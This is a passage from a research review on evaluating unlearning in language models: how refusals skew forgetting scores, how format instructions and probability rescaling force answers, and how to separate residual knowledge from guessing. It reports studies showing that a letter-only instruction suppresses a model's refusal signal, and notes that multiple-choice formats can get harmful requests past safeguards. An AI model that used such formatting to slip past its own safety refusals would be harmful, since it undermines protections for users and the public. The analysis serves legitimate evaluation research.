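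- The software that detects refusals treats a bare "No." as one, and Gu and colleagues reuse it in the second round. There, "no" means that the model is taking its refusal back. If the code follows their description, it counts some withdrawn refusals as steady ones.
- RMU+IDK learned to say things like "I cannot provide information". A model that has declined in those words doesn't contradict itself by admitting that it isn't sure it lacks the answer.

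Most importantly, the model is never asked for the answer in the follow-up. A model that stops refusing has not revealed a fact, and one with near-chance accuracy would probably only guess if asked to answer. Gu and colleagues describe steady refusal as necessary but not sufficient for honest unlearning, and they present it as a measure of what typical users will experience, which is a reasonable use. In a longer test with reworded follow-up questions, ReVa's rejection rate fell from 63.98% in the first round to 25.49% in the fifth, dropping by roughly a fifth each round. Someone who keeps asking will usually get past the refusal, whether or not the model still has the knowledge.

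### How refusals distort scores

Evaluators who never argue that refusal shows forgetting can still build that assumption into their scores. Suppose the reference answer is "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau". The reply "Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Geneva" repeats five of its six words in order, so its ROUGE recall is 0.83. The reply "I don't know" scores 0. Neither reply reveals the birthplace, but the scores suggest that a model giving the first remembers it well and a model giving the second has completely forgotten it. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes the same problem with ROUGE on forget-set questions, where a false answer can score highly because its phrasing resembles the reference. A retrained model that guessed sensibly would earn some of these points too. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that always refuses can therefore get a lower, and so "better", score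 than the retrained model it is supposed to match.

An AI judge can ignore shared phrasing, but many judges check only whether a reply contains the correct answer. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, the judge answers "yes" if a reply contains the full fact, even if the reply also contradicts it, and "no" otherwise. A refusal therefore gets a "no" and counts as forgetting.

Peleg and colleagues also ask their judge whether a reply reveals the fact, but they question the model in many more ways. Direct questions name the topic, reverse questions supply the fact and ask for the topic, and indirect questions leave the name out ("the disaster of January 1986"). Each type has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no reply reveals it. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct revealed all 25 Challenger facts before unlearning. After training on the researchers' own data with either JensUn or its successor, JensUn++,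 it revealed none. The training data contained no indirect questions, so this is good evidence that the effect extends beyond the trained wordings. But the test can't distinguish a lost fact from a broadly learned refusal, because the model would pass in either case.

Maccoby and Wang's judge classifies each non-leaking reply as a refusal, a fabrication or incoherent text. R²MU, a version of RMU for reasoning models, matched their own method's perfect score for forgotten answers, but at least 95% of its replies were incoherent. Their refusal rates can overstate how often a model refuses, because they are shares of the non-leaking replies only. A model trained on the "Reasoned IDK" targets described earlier had a rate of 74% on the smallest forget set, which works out to 20 refusals in 40 questions. On the next set its rate was 12.5%, or 8 refusals in 200 questions.

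### One hundred questions scored three ways

Some evaluators leave refusals out of the score, which avoids counting them as forgetting but changes which questions the score covers. In an invented example, two models are asked the same 100 open questions about a forgotten subject. Model A has had refusal training, and Model B never refuses.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 12 | 40 |
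| Wrong answers | 18 | 60 |
| Refusals | 70 | 0 |
| Score if refusals count as forgotten | 12% | 40% |
| Score if refusals are left out | 40% (12 of 30) | 40% (40 of 100) |
| Score if refusals count as unknown | 12% to 82% | 40% |

Model A seems to have lost far more knowledge than Model B by the first score and the same amount by the second. The third score involves no assumption about the 70 refused questions. Model A might retain none or all of those answers, so the evaluator can say only that it retains between 12 and 82 of the 100. Forcing it to answer the refused questions could narrow that range.

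Leaving out the refusals can bias the 40% score unless Model A refuses at random. If it refuses mainly when it is likely to be wrong, the 30 questions it answered are the ones it is most likely to get right, and 40% is too high for the whole set. The score could also be too low, because refusal training might work best on familiar facts and leave the model answering mostly questions about unfamiliar ones.

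The problem is worse in comparisons between models that refuse at different rates. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias tests, gives an example from outside unlearning. Its filter flagged replies from three models as refusals, but a manual check found that all the real refusals came from Llama 3.1. Leaving out those refusals would have changed the set of scored replies for that model alone.

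### Recognising a refusal

All three scores also require the evaluator to know which replies are refusals. Software commonly looks for stock phrases, but these can also occur in proper answers. For example, a model asked whether an author used pen names might reply that "there is no information about her pseudonyms". This is a negative answer about the author, but it matches a pattern meant to catch replies such as "I have no information about that". *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and uses a phrase matcher that ignores a reported absence of information unless the reply also contains an explicit refusal, such as "I cannot" or "I'm not sure". This rule can miss some refusals, since a model could also say "there is no information about her birthplace" to avoid giving a birthplace it knows.

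Gu and colleagues' detector has a similar weakness. It looks for phrases such as "I don't know" and single words such as "sorry", "unclear" and "unknown", so it would count "The natural host of this virus is unknown" as a refusal, although that might be the correct answer to a biology question. The researchers compared the detector with an AI judge on 4,000 replies from four unlearning methods. Of the replies that the detector flagged, the judge classified 87.6% as refusals. The detector flagged 90.6% of all the replies that the judge classified as refusals, and 2.3% of the rest.

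A 2.3% error rate in detecting refusals matters little for a model that refuses 60% of questions. But the original Zephyr model and RMU have rejection rates of 1.85% and 1.36%, which are lower than the error rate, so most of their "refusals" could be detection errors. Figures for how often these two models maintained their refusals therefore mean very little.

Where a refusal phrase appears in a reply helps show whether the reply is a refusal. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, 63 of the 67 replies that the filter flagged in one set were real refusals, including every reply that opened with the phrase. In the other four, the phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer at least 495 characters long. But an opening phrase is not enough for an unlearning test, because a model can apologise and then give the answer anyway. The instructions for the AI judge in *MLUBench* (2026) cover replies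 that begin with a refusal and later include some of the facts. A phrase matcher would record such a reply as a refusal even though the model had leaked the answer.

### Refusal as a goal and as an obstacle

Refusal may still be better for users than the alternatives. Gu and colleagues asked unlearned models about Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks. The RMU model produced a made-up description of the drug, and the NPO model repeated meaningless tokens. A person who trusted the made-up description could come to harm, whereas someone told "I don't know" would look elsewhere.

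Fabrications can also hurt the people that unlearning is meant to protect. Peleg and colleagues asked several unlearned models about a painful period in the singer Britney Spears's life. The GradDiff and NPO models generated false scandals, while JensUn++ produced a reply that it could not verify the information. The researchers consider such fabrications ethically and legally unacceptable, so they designed JensUn++ to refuse. Yang and colleagues also value refusals because they are coherent. However, refusals carry a privacy risk too, because a distinctive one can show outsiders what a developer tried to remove. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) found that simple classifiers could often detect from a model's replies that it had undergone unlearning.

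An evaluator cannot tell from a refusal whether a model still has the knowledge. This matters to people who asked a company to delete their data, since they may want more than a model that declines to discuss them. Yoon and colleagues object to withholding knowledge only when developers present it as removing that knowledge. They consider whether a model that has lost the material should refuse or guess to be a separate policy question.

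Removing knowledge and teaching refusal are compatible aims as long as evaluators test them separately. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* sets one requirement for knowledge and another for behaviour. When the model cannot refuse, it should rank the correct answer neither consistently first nor consistently last. In open conversation, it should refuse questions about forgotten material and answer the rest. One method it compares steers the model towards refusal by altering its activations while it runs. That method did well on open questions, but the model picked the correct answer 45.83% of the time when it could not refuse.

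## How a format instruction turns a refusal into an answer

In the literature, "forcing" refers to three ways evaluators try to get past a refusal. One is to add a format instruction, such as "You must answer Yes or No", to the model's input. Because the instruction is part of the input, it can change every probability the model computes, but the model may still refuse.

Rescaling doesn't change the input. The evaluator takes only the probabilities of the permitted answers and divides each by their sum. This always produces an answer, even if the model would otherwise have written "I don't know".

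The evaluator can also supply candidate answers, as in "Was he born in Vienna, Rantzau or Berlin?" The model then only has to choose the correct answer, Rantzau, over two alternatives, which may take less knowledge than producing the name unprompted.

Many tests combine these operations. An evaluator using WMDP typically lists four options, asks for a letter and compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D. In the tests of DF-MCQ, the instruction "You must answer Yes or No" accompanies a question that names a single candidate answer. If such a test shows that a model knows something, it matters which operation produced the answer.

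### What rescaling discards

Suppose a model responds to "Was Wilhelm Wattenbach born in Rantzau?" with a probability of 0.03 for "Yes", 0.02 for "No" and 0.95 for a refusal. The two permitted answers add up to 0.05, so rescaling gives 0.03/0.05 = 0.60 for yes and 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 for no. Very different models can produce the same result:

| Yes | No | Refusal | Yes after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
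| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.000003 | 0.000002 | 0.999995 | 0.60 |

Rescaling keeps the ratio of yes to no, which is 3 to 2 in every row, but discards the total probability of the permitted answers. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model would otherwise have refused, answered, or written something else. A tiny change in probability can also reverse the result. In the last row, raising the probability of "No" by 0.000002 would lower the rescaled probability of "Yes" from 60% to 43%.

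Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, call this total the option mass, though strictly they add up the probabilities of the options' first tokens. They treat a median option mass below 0.5 as a warning. The model in the first row is far below that, at 0.05.

In one experiment, the prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asked how many of 100 readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted replies. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable next token for Qwen3-4B was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question first. The median option mass of the five numbers was about 10⁻¹⁵. Rescaling these tiny probabilities still produced forecasts, but across three Qwen3 models they were no better than chance. Their AUC, which measures how well a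 score separates correct cases from incorrect ones, was 0.49, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", a number became the natural continuation and the AUC rose to 0.62.

The rescaled score can still be useful when the option mass is tiny. Guo and colleagues also asked the models whether their own answers to trivia questions were true. The tokens "True" and "False" had a combined median probability of at most 5 in 100 million, because the models were about to write something else, usually the label of one of the two choices. Yet the rescaled probability of "True" separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86.

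When a refusing model's rescaled answers look like guesses, the model may have lost the fact, or the leftover probabilities may carry no information about what it knows. A control model could help distinguish these two cases. If a developer trained a copy of the original model to give the same refusals but left its knowledge intact, rescaling should recover the copy's answers. If it didn't, its failure on the unlearned model would be little evidence that the fact was gone.

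Evaluators seldom report how likely a model is to reply with a valid answer and nothing else, a figure that would alert readers to this problem. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, measured this probability for models asked for a number. For a range of 30 numbers, it ranged from 0.21 to nearly 1 in the chat-model set-ups that the researchers kept for their main analysis, and was as low as 0.002 in others. They knew of no earlier study on the topic that had reported it.

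### First tokens and written answers

Rescaling usually uses only the first token of the reply, which can indicate a different answer from the one the model goes on to write. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this happens. The model may open with a preamble, as in "I believe the answer is A", so that the first token is not a permitted answer. Or the first token may only look like an answer, as in "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is an article.

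Unlearning can create a version of the second problem. If a JensUn model were asked whether Wattenbach was born in Rantzau and gave its trained reply, "No idea", an evaluator who read only the first token would record the answer as "No".

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the option with the most probable first token differed from the model's written choice. They gave six chat models 414 survey questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. The two differed 66% of the time for Llama2-7B and 13% of the time for the much larger Llama2-70B. Refusals accounted for much of the mismatch, but far from all of it.

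On general-knowledge questions, Llama2-7B got 34.9% correct when judged by its first token and 41.0% when judged by its written answers, so the first-token method understated its ability. On one subject, moral scenarios, the model failed completely in writing because it refused every question, but the first-token method still gave it a score. An evaluator of an unlearned model faces the same choice between written replies, which show what a user would get, and first-token probabilities, which may show knowledge the user would not see.

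Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch but did not end it. It fell in five of the six models as Wang and colleagues moved from asking for one of the options to asking the model to start with a single letter. Showing the format by example backfired because the example also suggested an answer. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the first-token reading for Llama2-70B was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest plain instruction.

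### What a letter instruction does inside a model

A format instruction affects the model itself, whereas rescaling changes only the scoring. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) looked for that effect inside two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Neither model had undergone unlearning. Their refusals came from normal safety training and mostly expressed unwillingness.

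The researchers asked both models every public WMDP question in two forms. The multiple-choice form kept the four options and added an instruction to output only the letter of the correct one. The open form left out the options, which meant rewording 830 questions, for example by changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes".

The researchers sampled ten replies to each open question from Llama and eight from Qwen, then searched them for refusal phrases. About 10% of Llama's replies and 1.3% of Qwen's were refusals. When the researchers put the questions in multiple-choice form, they took the most probable next token and counted anything other than A, B, C or D as a refusal. They found almost none, even among questions that Llama had refused in at least six of ten open replies. In multiple-choice form, Llama also got those questions right about as often as the ones it had never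 refused, so its refusals were not a sign of missing knowledge.

Epifantsev and colleagues followed the prediction through the model's layers to see where the two forms diverge. Only the last layer produces the actual probabilities, so they used a tuned lens, a small trained conversion for each layer that estimates what the model would predict if it stopped there. They measured refusal in Llama by the probability of the token "I", which opened 99.5% of its refusals to the open questions and 1.7% of its other replies. For Qwen they used "I" and "As".

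| Layers in which | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| the correct letter becomes probable (multiple choice) | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| the refusal token builds up (open questions) | 11–25 | 16–35 |

With multiple-choice questions, the correct letter rose steeply while the refusal token stayed near zero in every layer. With open questions, the refusal token rose gradually, and rose higher for questions the model usually refused. Epifantsev and colleagues conclude that a fast route for selecting an option suppresses the slower process that leads to a refusal.

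With open questions, Llama's refusal token begins to rise around layer 11, before the answer letter becomes probable in the multiple-choice form. So the letter can't replace the refusal just by becoming probable first, and something must already be suppressing the refusal by then. The researchers also trained a separate lens for each form, which makes small differences in timing hard to interpret.

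Another measurement does not depend on the first word of a refusal. The researchers averaged the model's activations over prompts it refused, and again over prompts it answered, using a separate safety dataset. The difference between the averages is the refusal direction. They then measured how closely the activations for each WMDP question aligned with it, using cosine similarity, where 0 means no alignment and 1 means the same direction. At layer 11 of Llama the results were:

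| Prompt | Alignment with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |
| Open questions that Llama mostly refused | 0.11–0.12 |
| The same questions in multiple-choice form | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless prompts | about 0.03 |

The multiple-choice form removed nearly all of the signal above the harmless level. This is better evidence than the near-zero probability of "I", because any model that obeyed the letter instruction would show that, whatever was happening inside it. In Qwen3-8B the difference was in the same direction but tiny, and the researchers, who had only 67 refused questions to measure, call that result suggestive.

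They tested causation by disabling attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They ranked Llama's heads by how strongly each one's output favoured the four answer letters, disabled the top ten, and repeated the multiple-choice versions of questions that the model usually refused to answer in open form. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect.

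Epifantsev and colleagues take this as direct evidence that selecting a letter competes with refusing. It is, but the competition may be fairly trivial, because anything that weakens the letters gives the other tokens a larger share, whether or not the letters were blocking a refusal from forming. The disabled heads also sit in roughly layers 24 to 31, well after the letter has become probable. Disabling them in Qwen3-8B mostly left the letter in place and did not bring refusal back. Refusal also did not return in Llama when the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation, demanded a letter, which is the situation the test was supposed to explain.

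### Separating the instruction from the options

In these experiments, the multiple-choice form adds both a list of options and an instruction to the open form. To separate their effects, Epifantsev and colleagues used 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. Every version of the prompt kept the four options and ended with "Answer:". Some added a role sentence introducing the question as multiple-choice with exactly one correct option. Others added both the role sentence and a format instruction to reply with only the letter.

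| Added to the question and its four options | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.5 |
| Role sentence | 0.34–0.52 |
| Role sentence and format instruction | about 0.05 |

The format instruction raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Moving the instruction between the system prompt and the user's message made no measurable difference, and three different wordings gave similar results. Qwen3-8B also gave a letter only when told to.

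This is the paper's most useful result for interpreting a forced answer. Even when the right answer was among the listed options, Llama began its reply with "I", the marker of refusal, about half the time. Listing the options therefore did little to prevent refusals here, and most of the reduction came from the format instruction. Some of the replies beginning with "I" may not be refusals, because the researchers checked the marker only on open questions. When options are listed, "I" could also begin "I think it's B". But most of these replies probably are refusals, since Llama usually refused these questions.

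Every version included the answer options, so the experiment does not show how the instruction would affect answers without them. A yes-or-no question has no list of competing answers, so "You must answer Yes or No" might work better or worse than the letter instruction does here.

Multiple-choice formats can also get harmful requests past a model's safeguards, which is why Epifantsev and colleagues recommend pairing these tests with open questions.

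### Whether "I don't know" gives way in the same manner

This account could explain the forced answers of an unlearned model only if four things were true. First, the refusal would have to come from the model itself. In the energy-based method described earlier, outside software acts on the reply, and no instruction in the prompt can change what that software does. Second, "I don't know" would have to depend on much the same internal signal as "I can't help with that". Third, refusal training would have to leave that signal weak enough for an instruction to override. Fourth, the model would still have to contain the fact, or the forced answer would be a guess.

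*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on the internal signal. The researchers built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set includes a question the model could not know the answer to, for example because it concerns someone fictional, and a similar question asking for something the model should not provide, such as a real person's private details. The other two prompts are answerable versions of these. The researchers studied three chat models, each in its original form and after extra training in both kinds of refusal.

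For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues computed the average change in activations between the answerable prompt and the refused one. The two changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they matched best. The two kinds differed markedly only in the last layers. Son and colleagues infer that a model first selects refusal and then the reason for it. If a format instruction acts on that first step, it should work on both kinds of refusal.

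The overlap is asymmetric, though. A classifier trained to recognise safety refusals also recognised "don't know" refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. One trained on "don't know" refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. "Don't know" refusals therefore seem to involve something that safety refusals lack, and Epifantsev and colleagues' measurements could have missed it because they rely on a safety dataset.

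Other work supports this. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmless requests that only looked unsafe, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in other categories, such as incomplete or unanswerable questions. Using a direction computed from all categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that refusals due to ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety overlap only partly. On this evidence, a letter instruction would probably weaken an "I don't know" refusal, but perhaps less than it weakened Llama's safety refusals.

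If any of the refusal signal survives an instruction to answer yes or no, it could distort the answer. In the last layer of Son and colleagues' Llama model, the shared direction made words like "sorry" more probable and words like "yes" and "sure" less probable. The remaining signal might therefore push the model towards "No" for reasons unrelated to the fact. Evaluators usually worry about the opposite bias, towards "Yes".

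None of these models had undergone unlearning, so it is unclear how refusal training affects the signal. A model whose refusal training used only short, direct questions might refuse only prompts that resemble them, and adding a format instruction could then be enough to make it answer. A model trained on many kinds of prompt, including some with format instructions, might still refuse.

### How far models comply

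The effect of a format instruction varies a great deal, even in ordinary models. In an early demonstration, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gave ten models the 62 statements of a political questionnaire, which offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. Without an instruction to choose, even the most compliant model gave a valid answer only 76% of the time, and four of the ten never did.

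In 95 of 100 sampled invalid replies, the models said they couldn't express an opinion, but most went on to present arguments. The researchers classed only 6 replies as refusing to answer.

They then added four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label." The next insisted that the model had to pick an option, and the last two claimed that the user would otherwise lose a job, or lose a job and a grandmother. The results depended heavily on the model:

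- Mistral 7B v0.1 gave valid answers every time, whichever instruction it received.
- The two GPT-3.5 models gave at least 80.6% valid answers.
- The Llama2 models complied with the two plain instructions but stopped when the threats appeared.
- The two GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any of them.

More pressure therefore does not reliably produce more answers, and its effect also depends on the kind of question. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) compared prompts that forced an answer to different degrees. On a task about offensive language, models tended to refuse more when the prompt did not force an answer, with refusal rates of 74% for Llama2-13B and 40% for Gemma2-9B. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the wording made almost no difference.

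Newer models mostly comply when the choice is harmless. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) asked twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose between two reasonable courses of action, A and B, in everyday situations. Of 148,500 replies in English, only 1.79% were neither A nor B, and 51 were explicit refusals. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) let 25 models reply in their own words to people asking for advice. In early trials most models often stayed neutral, so the researchers told them to recommend exactly one of two actions. In 4% of replies, a judge model still couldn't tell which action the model had chosen.

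Everyday dilemmas give models less reason to refuse than political statements do, so these figures don't prove that models have become more compliant since 2024. The figures are also averages, which can hide questions that a model never answers. In Didenko and colleagues' test, four models never gave a usable answer to certain questions in 30 attempts at each. The 38 such combinations of model and question account for about 43% of all unusable replies. In an unlearned model, the questions that never get a usable answer are likely to be those in the forget set, since the model learned to refuse them. A high overall compliance rate would then be little evidence that the model answers forget-set questions.

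Even when a model complies, its forced answer may not match what it would otherwise write. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to take a clear stance on the same statements in free text, such as a blog post. On 19 of the 62 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple-choice form and mostly disagreed in free text. No statement showed the opposite shift. These were opinions, and a well-learned fact should be more stable. But a fact that unlearning has weakened may not be, so the answer could depend as much on the format as on what the model still knows.

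## Telling residual knowledge from guessing

An unlearned model that picks Rantzau as Wattenbach's birthplace may be doing no better than a model that never read about him. Residual knowledge is only the unlearned model's advantage over that second model, so an evaluator needs to know how well the second model would do.

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, turn this comparison into a formula for image classifiers. They make many copies of each forget-set image, with changes too small for a person to notice, and compute:

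r = P(unlearned model is right) / P(retrained model is right)

A ratio above 1 suggests residual knowledge. The same formula could apply to questions, with reworded versions in place of altered images. If the unlearned model picks Rantzau over Vienna and Berlin in 66% of wordings and the retrained model does so in 55%, the ratio is 1.2. If both pick it in 66% of wordings, the ratio is 1 and shows no sign of residual knowledge, although 66% is twice the chance level.

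Hsu and colleagues' results show how far the retrained model can be from chance. They made models forget half the training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Guessing would get 10% of those images right. The retrained model, which had never seen them, got 90.5% right because it had learned the class from the other half. A model unlearned by gradient ascent got 38.6% right. That model has lost far too much, since it does much worse than the retrained model, yet a comparison with chance would suggest that it remembers a lot.

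Language models show a smaller gap of the same kind. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning methods on questions about Harry Potter chapters and compared the results with a reference model trained without the forget set. The original model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.594, and the reference model gave them 0.289. The RMU model gave them 0.002, which is much too low, and it had also lost the material it was meant to retain. Even the reference model's figure may be too high, because that model started from Llama 2, whose original training data probably included Harry Potter.

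A reference model is useful in other tests too. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned several unlearned models on 40 of the 400 questions in a TOFU forget set, to see how quickly the models would recover the rest. The average probability of a correct answer rose by 0.67 for RMU, 0.47 for NPO and 0.15 for their own method, SHRED. It also rose by 0.05 for the retrained model, which had nothing to recover, so only a rise beyond that is evidence of surviving knowledge.

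Evaluators who lack a retrained model need a substitute. *RUB* (2025) describes one option, checking that the unlearned model differs enough from the original on the forget set and still performs well elsewhere, but a model that has only learned to refuse would pass. For forced answers, the more common substitute is the chance level.

### Why chance level is only a stand-in

A chance level of 25% applies to a model that has no basis for choosing among four options, but even a model that never saw the forget set usually has some. It may guess a nationality from a name, as with Wattenbach, or rule out absurd options. If it can rule out two of the four, it will score 50% without knowing anything about the forgotten subject.

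A model can score well above chance on WMDP's biology questions without knowing the biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also showed three language models the options without the questions, and dropped the 405 items that all three still got right, leaving 868 of the 1,273. If the models had been guessing independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20.

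O'Brien and colleagues also built something close to a model that never saw the material. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They tested the models in two ways:

- **Separate scoring.** The researchers measured how probable the model found each answer, without showing it the alternatives. The filtered models scored at chance.
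- **Multiple choice.** On the 868 harder questions, the filtered models scored slightly higher than models that had learned the material and then undergone circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text.

The multiple-choice result means that a model can score lower after suppression than if it had never learned the material. The filter may have let some biology through, but the filtered models scored at chance when no options were listed, which suggests that their advantage came mostly from comparing options. An unlearned model that scores 25% on WMDP may therefore be below the proper baseline.

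Another weakness of WMDP is that many of its questions may not depend on the forget corpus (the documents that serve as its forget set). Hu and colleagues searched the corpus for the longer words in each correct answer and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. They read five of the cybersecurity matches and judged that only one reflected shared knowledge. In one of the other four, the correct answer mentioned a special character in a password, and the match was the word "specially" in a passage about graphics memory.

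From this, Hu and colleagues estimate that the corpus teaches the answers to about 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. The estimate is very rough, because one fifth of 46.1% is about 9% and five examples are too few to establish a rate. The search also missed answers without long words and facts the corpus phrases differently, so the true share could be higher. They also have a reason to play down this test, because SHRED lowers the cybersecurity score by only three to five points.

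Still, a model that had lost everything in the corpus could probably answer many of these questions, so its score would not fall to 25%. Hu and colleagues think that methods such as RMU lower the score much further because they disrupt reasoning about the whole subject. That may suit Li and colleagues' original purpose of removing a dangerous ability wherever the model had acquired it, but it doesn't match the retraining standard, under which the model should keep whatever it learned from other documents.

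### Yes-bias and discrimination

Yes-or-no questions have no list of options to compare, but they allow another error because many models tend to answer yes regardless of the truth (yes-bias).

Suppose an evaluator turns a forget set into 50 true and 50 false statements and forces an unlearned model to answer yes or no to each. The model answers yes to 40 of the true statements and 35 of the false ones. Its accuracy on the true statements alone is 80%, but only 15 of its answers to the false statements are correct, so its overall accuracy is 55%.

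Two rates fully describe this behaviour. The hit rate, H, is the share of true statements that get a yes, here 0.80. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of false statements that get a yes, here 0.70. Discrimination is H minus F, here ten percentage points.

Psychologists often measure discrimination with d-prime, which comes from signal detection theory. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the theory to language models. It assumes that each statement produces some amount of evidence inside the model, and that the model says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from one statement to the next along a bell curve, and the curve for true statements is centred higher than the curve for false ones if the model knows something. The two measures are:

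d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. D-prime (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold, and a negative value means a bias towards answering yes. In the example, d′ is 0.84 − 0.52, or about 0.32, and c is −0.68, so the model has a strong yes-bias and little discrimination.

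Someone tossing a coin for each of the 100 statements would get at least 55 right about 18% of the time, so a score of 55 is weak evidence of knowledge. It is equally weak evidence of ignorance, because a model whose true accuracy was 60% would score 55 or less about as often. If the model kept getting 55% right, the evaluator would need about 270 statements before a coin-tosser had less than a 5% chance of doing as well.

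The same accuracy can also correspond to different values of d-prime. In each row below, the model judges 55 of the 100 statements correctly. The last column gives the probability of doing at least as well by answering yes to the same number of statements chosen at random.

| Yes to true statements | Yes to false statements | d′ | c | Random yeses do as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 0.25 | −0.03 | 21% |
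| 40 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 0.32 | −0.68 | 18% |
| 49 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 0.88 | −1.61 | 6% |

The model in the last row answers no only seven times, but six of those answers are correct. It gets more credit under d-prime because a model that answers yes to almost everything has few chances to reveal remaining knowledge. This credit depends on the bell curves being a fair description, and seven answers are not much evidence.

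If a model answers yes to every true statement or no to every false one, the formula gives an infinite result. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to each count of yes answers and 1 to each total number of statements. With this correction, a model that answers yes to all 100 statements has a d-prime of 0.

These measures are useful only if d-prime stays roughly the same when the threshold changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by trying to shift models' bias and found that it was approximately true. D-prime changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, and the change was statistically reliable in 28 of 72 comparisons. In 14 of the comparisons, no model was already giving nearly the same answer every time. The criterion changed reliably in all of these, and d-prime in three.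 A change of 0.14 is small compared with the d-prime of a model with good knowledge of its subject, but it is almost half of the 0.32 in the example. An evaluator who finds a d-prime that low should repeat the test with other instructions.

D-prime needs a baseline as well, because a retrained model that guesses from names could also have a positive d-prime. The unlearned model's d-prime points to residual knowledge only if it is higher than the retrained model's. This applies to any yes-or-no test of unlearning, including the one Sun and colleagues used for DF-MCQ.

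### What entropy leaves out

Some evaluators look at how uncertain a model is instead of how often it is right. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

Entropy = −Σ p × ln p

The sum runs over the answers, and p is the probability of each one. With two answers, entropy is highest at ln 2, or about 0.693, when each has a probability of 0.5, and lowest at 0, when the model is certain. A model that has lost a fact should be uncertain about it, so high entropy can look like a sign of successful unlearning.

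But entropy does not depend on which answer is correct. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.65 on every yes-or-no question. Its entropy is 0.647 nats, or 93% of the maximum, yet an evaluator who picks the more probable answer will be correct every time.

| Probability of yes | Entropy | Accuracy of the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 if the statement is true, 0.35 if false | 0.647 | 100% |
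| 0.99 if the statement is true, 0.01 if false | 0.056 | 100% |
| 0.99 whether the statement is true or false | 0.056 | 50% |

The last model's answers have very low entropy, but it retains no knowledge. An evaluator who relied on entropy would conclude that it retains more than the first model, when it actually retains less.

A developer could move a model from the second row to the first without removing any knowledge. Dividing the model's raw token scores by 7.4 would lower a probability of 0.99 to 0.65 and leave the order of the answers unchanged. Unlearning methods that make predictions more uniform might do something similar, so their results need an accuracy check. The check should score the model's most probable answer to each question, because answers sampled in proportion to their probabilities would be right only 65% of the time.

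Averaging probabilities across questions before computing entropy can also make a confident model look uncertain. If a model gives yes a probability of 0.99 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half, its average probability of yes is 0.5. The entropy of that average is 0.693 nats, although the model is nearly certain of every answer. An evaluator should therefore compute the entropy for each question before averaging.

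Evaluators also can't assume that every model retrained without a fact would show high entropy, with its probability spread evenly across possible answers. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, TOFU's reference model had never seen an invented author's birth date but still stated a specific wrong one, though we can't tell from the reply alone how probable that date was.

### Forcing only the refused questions

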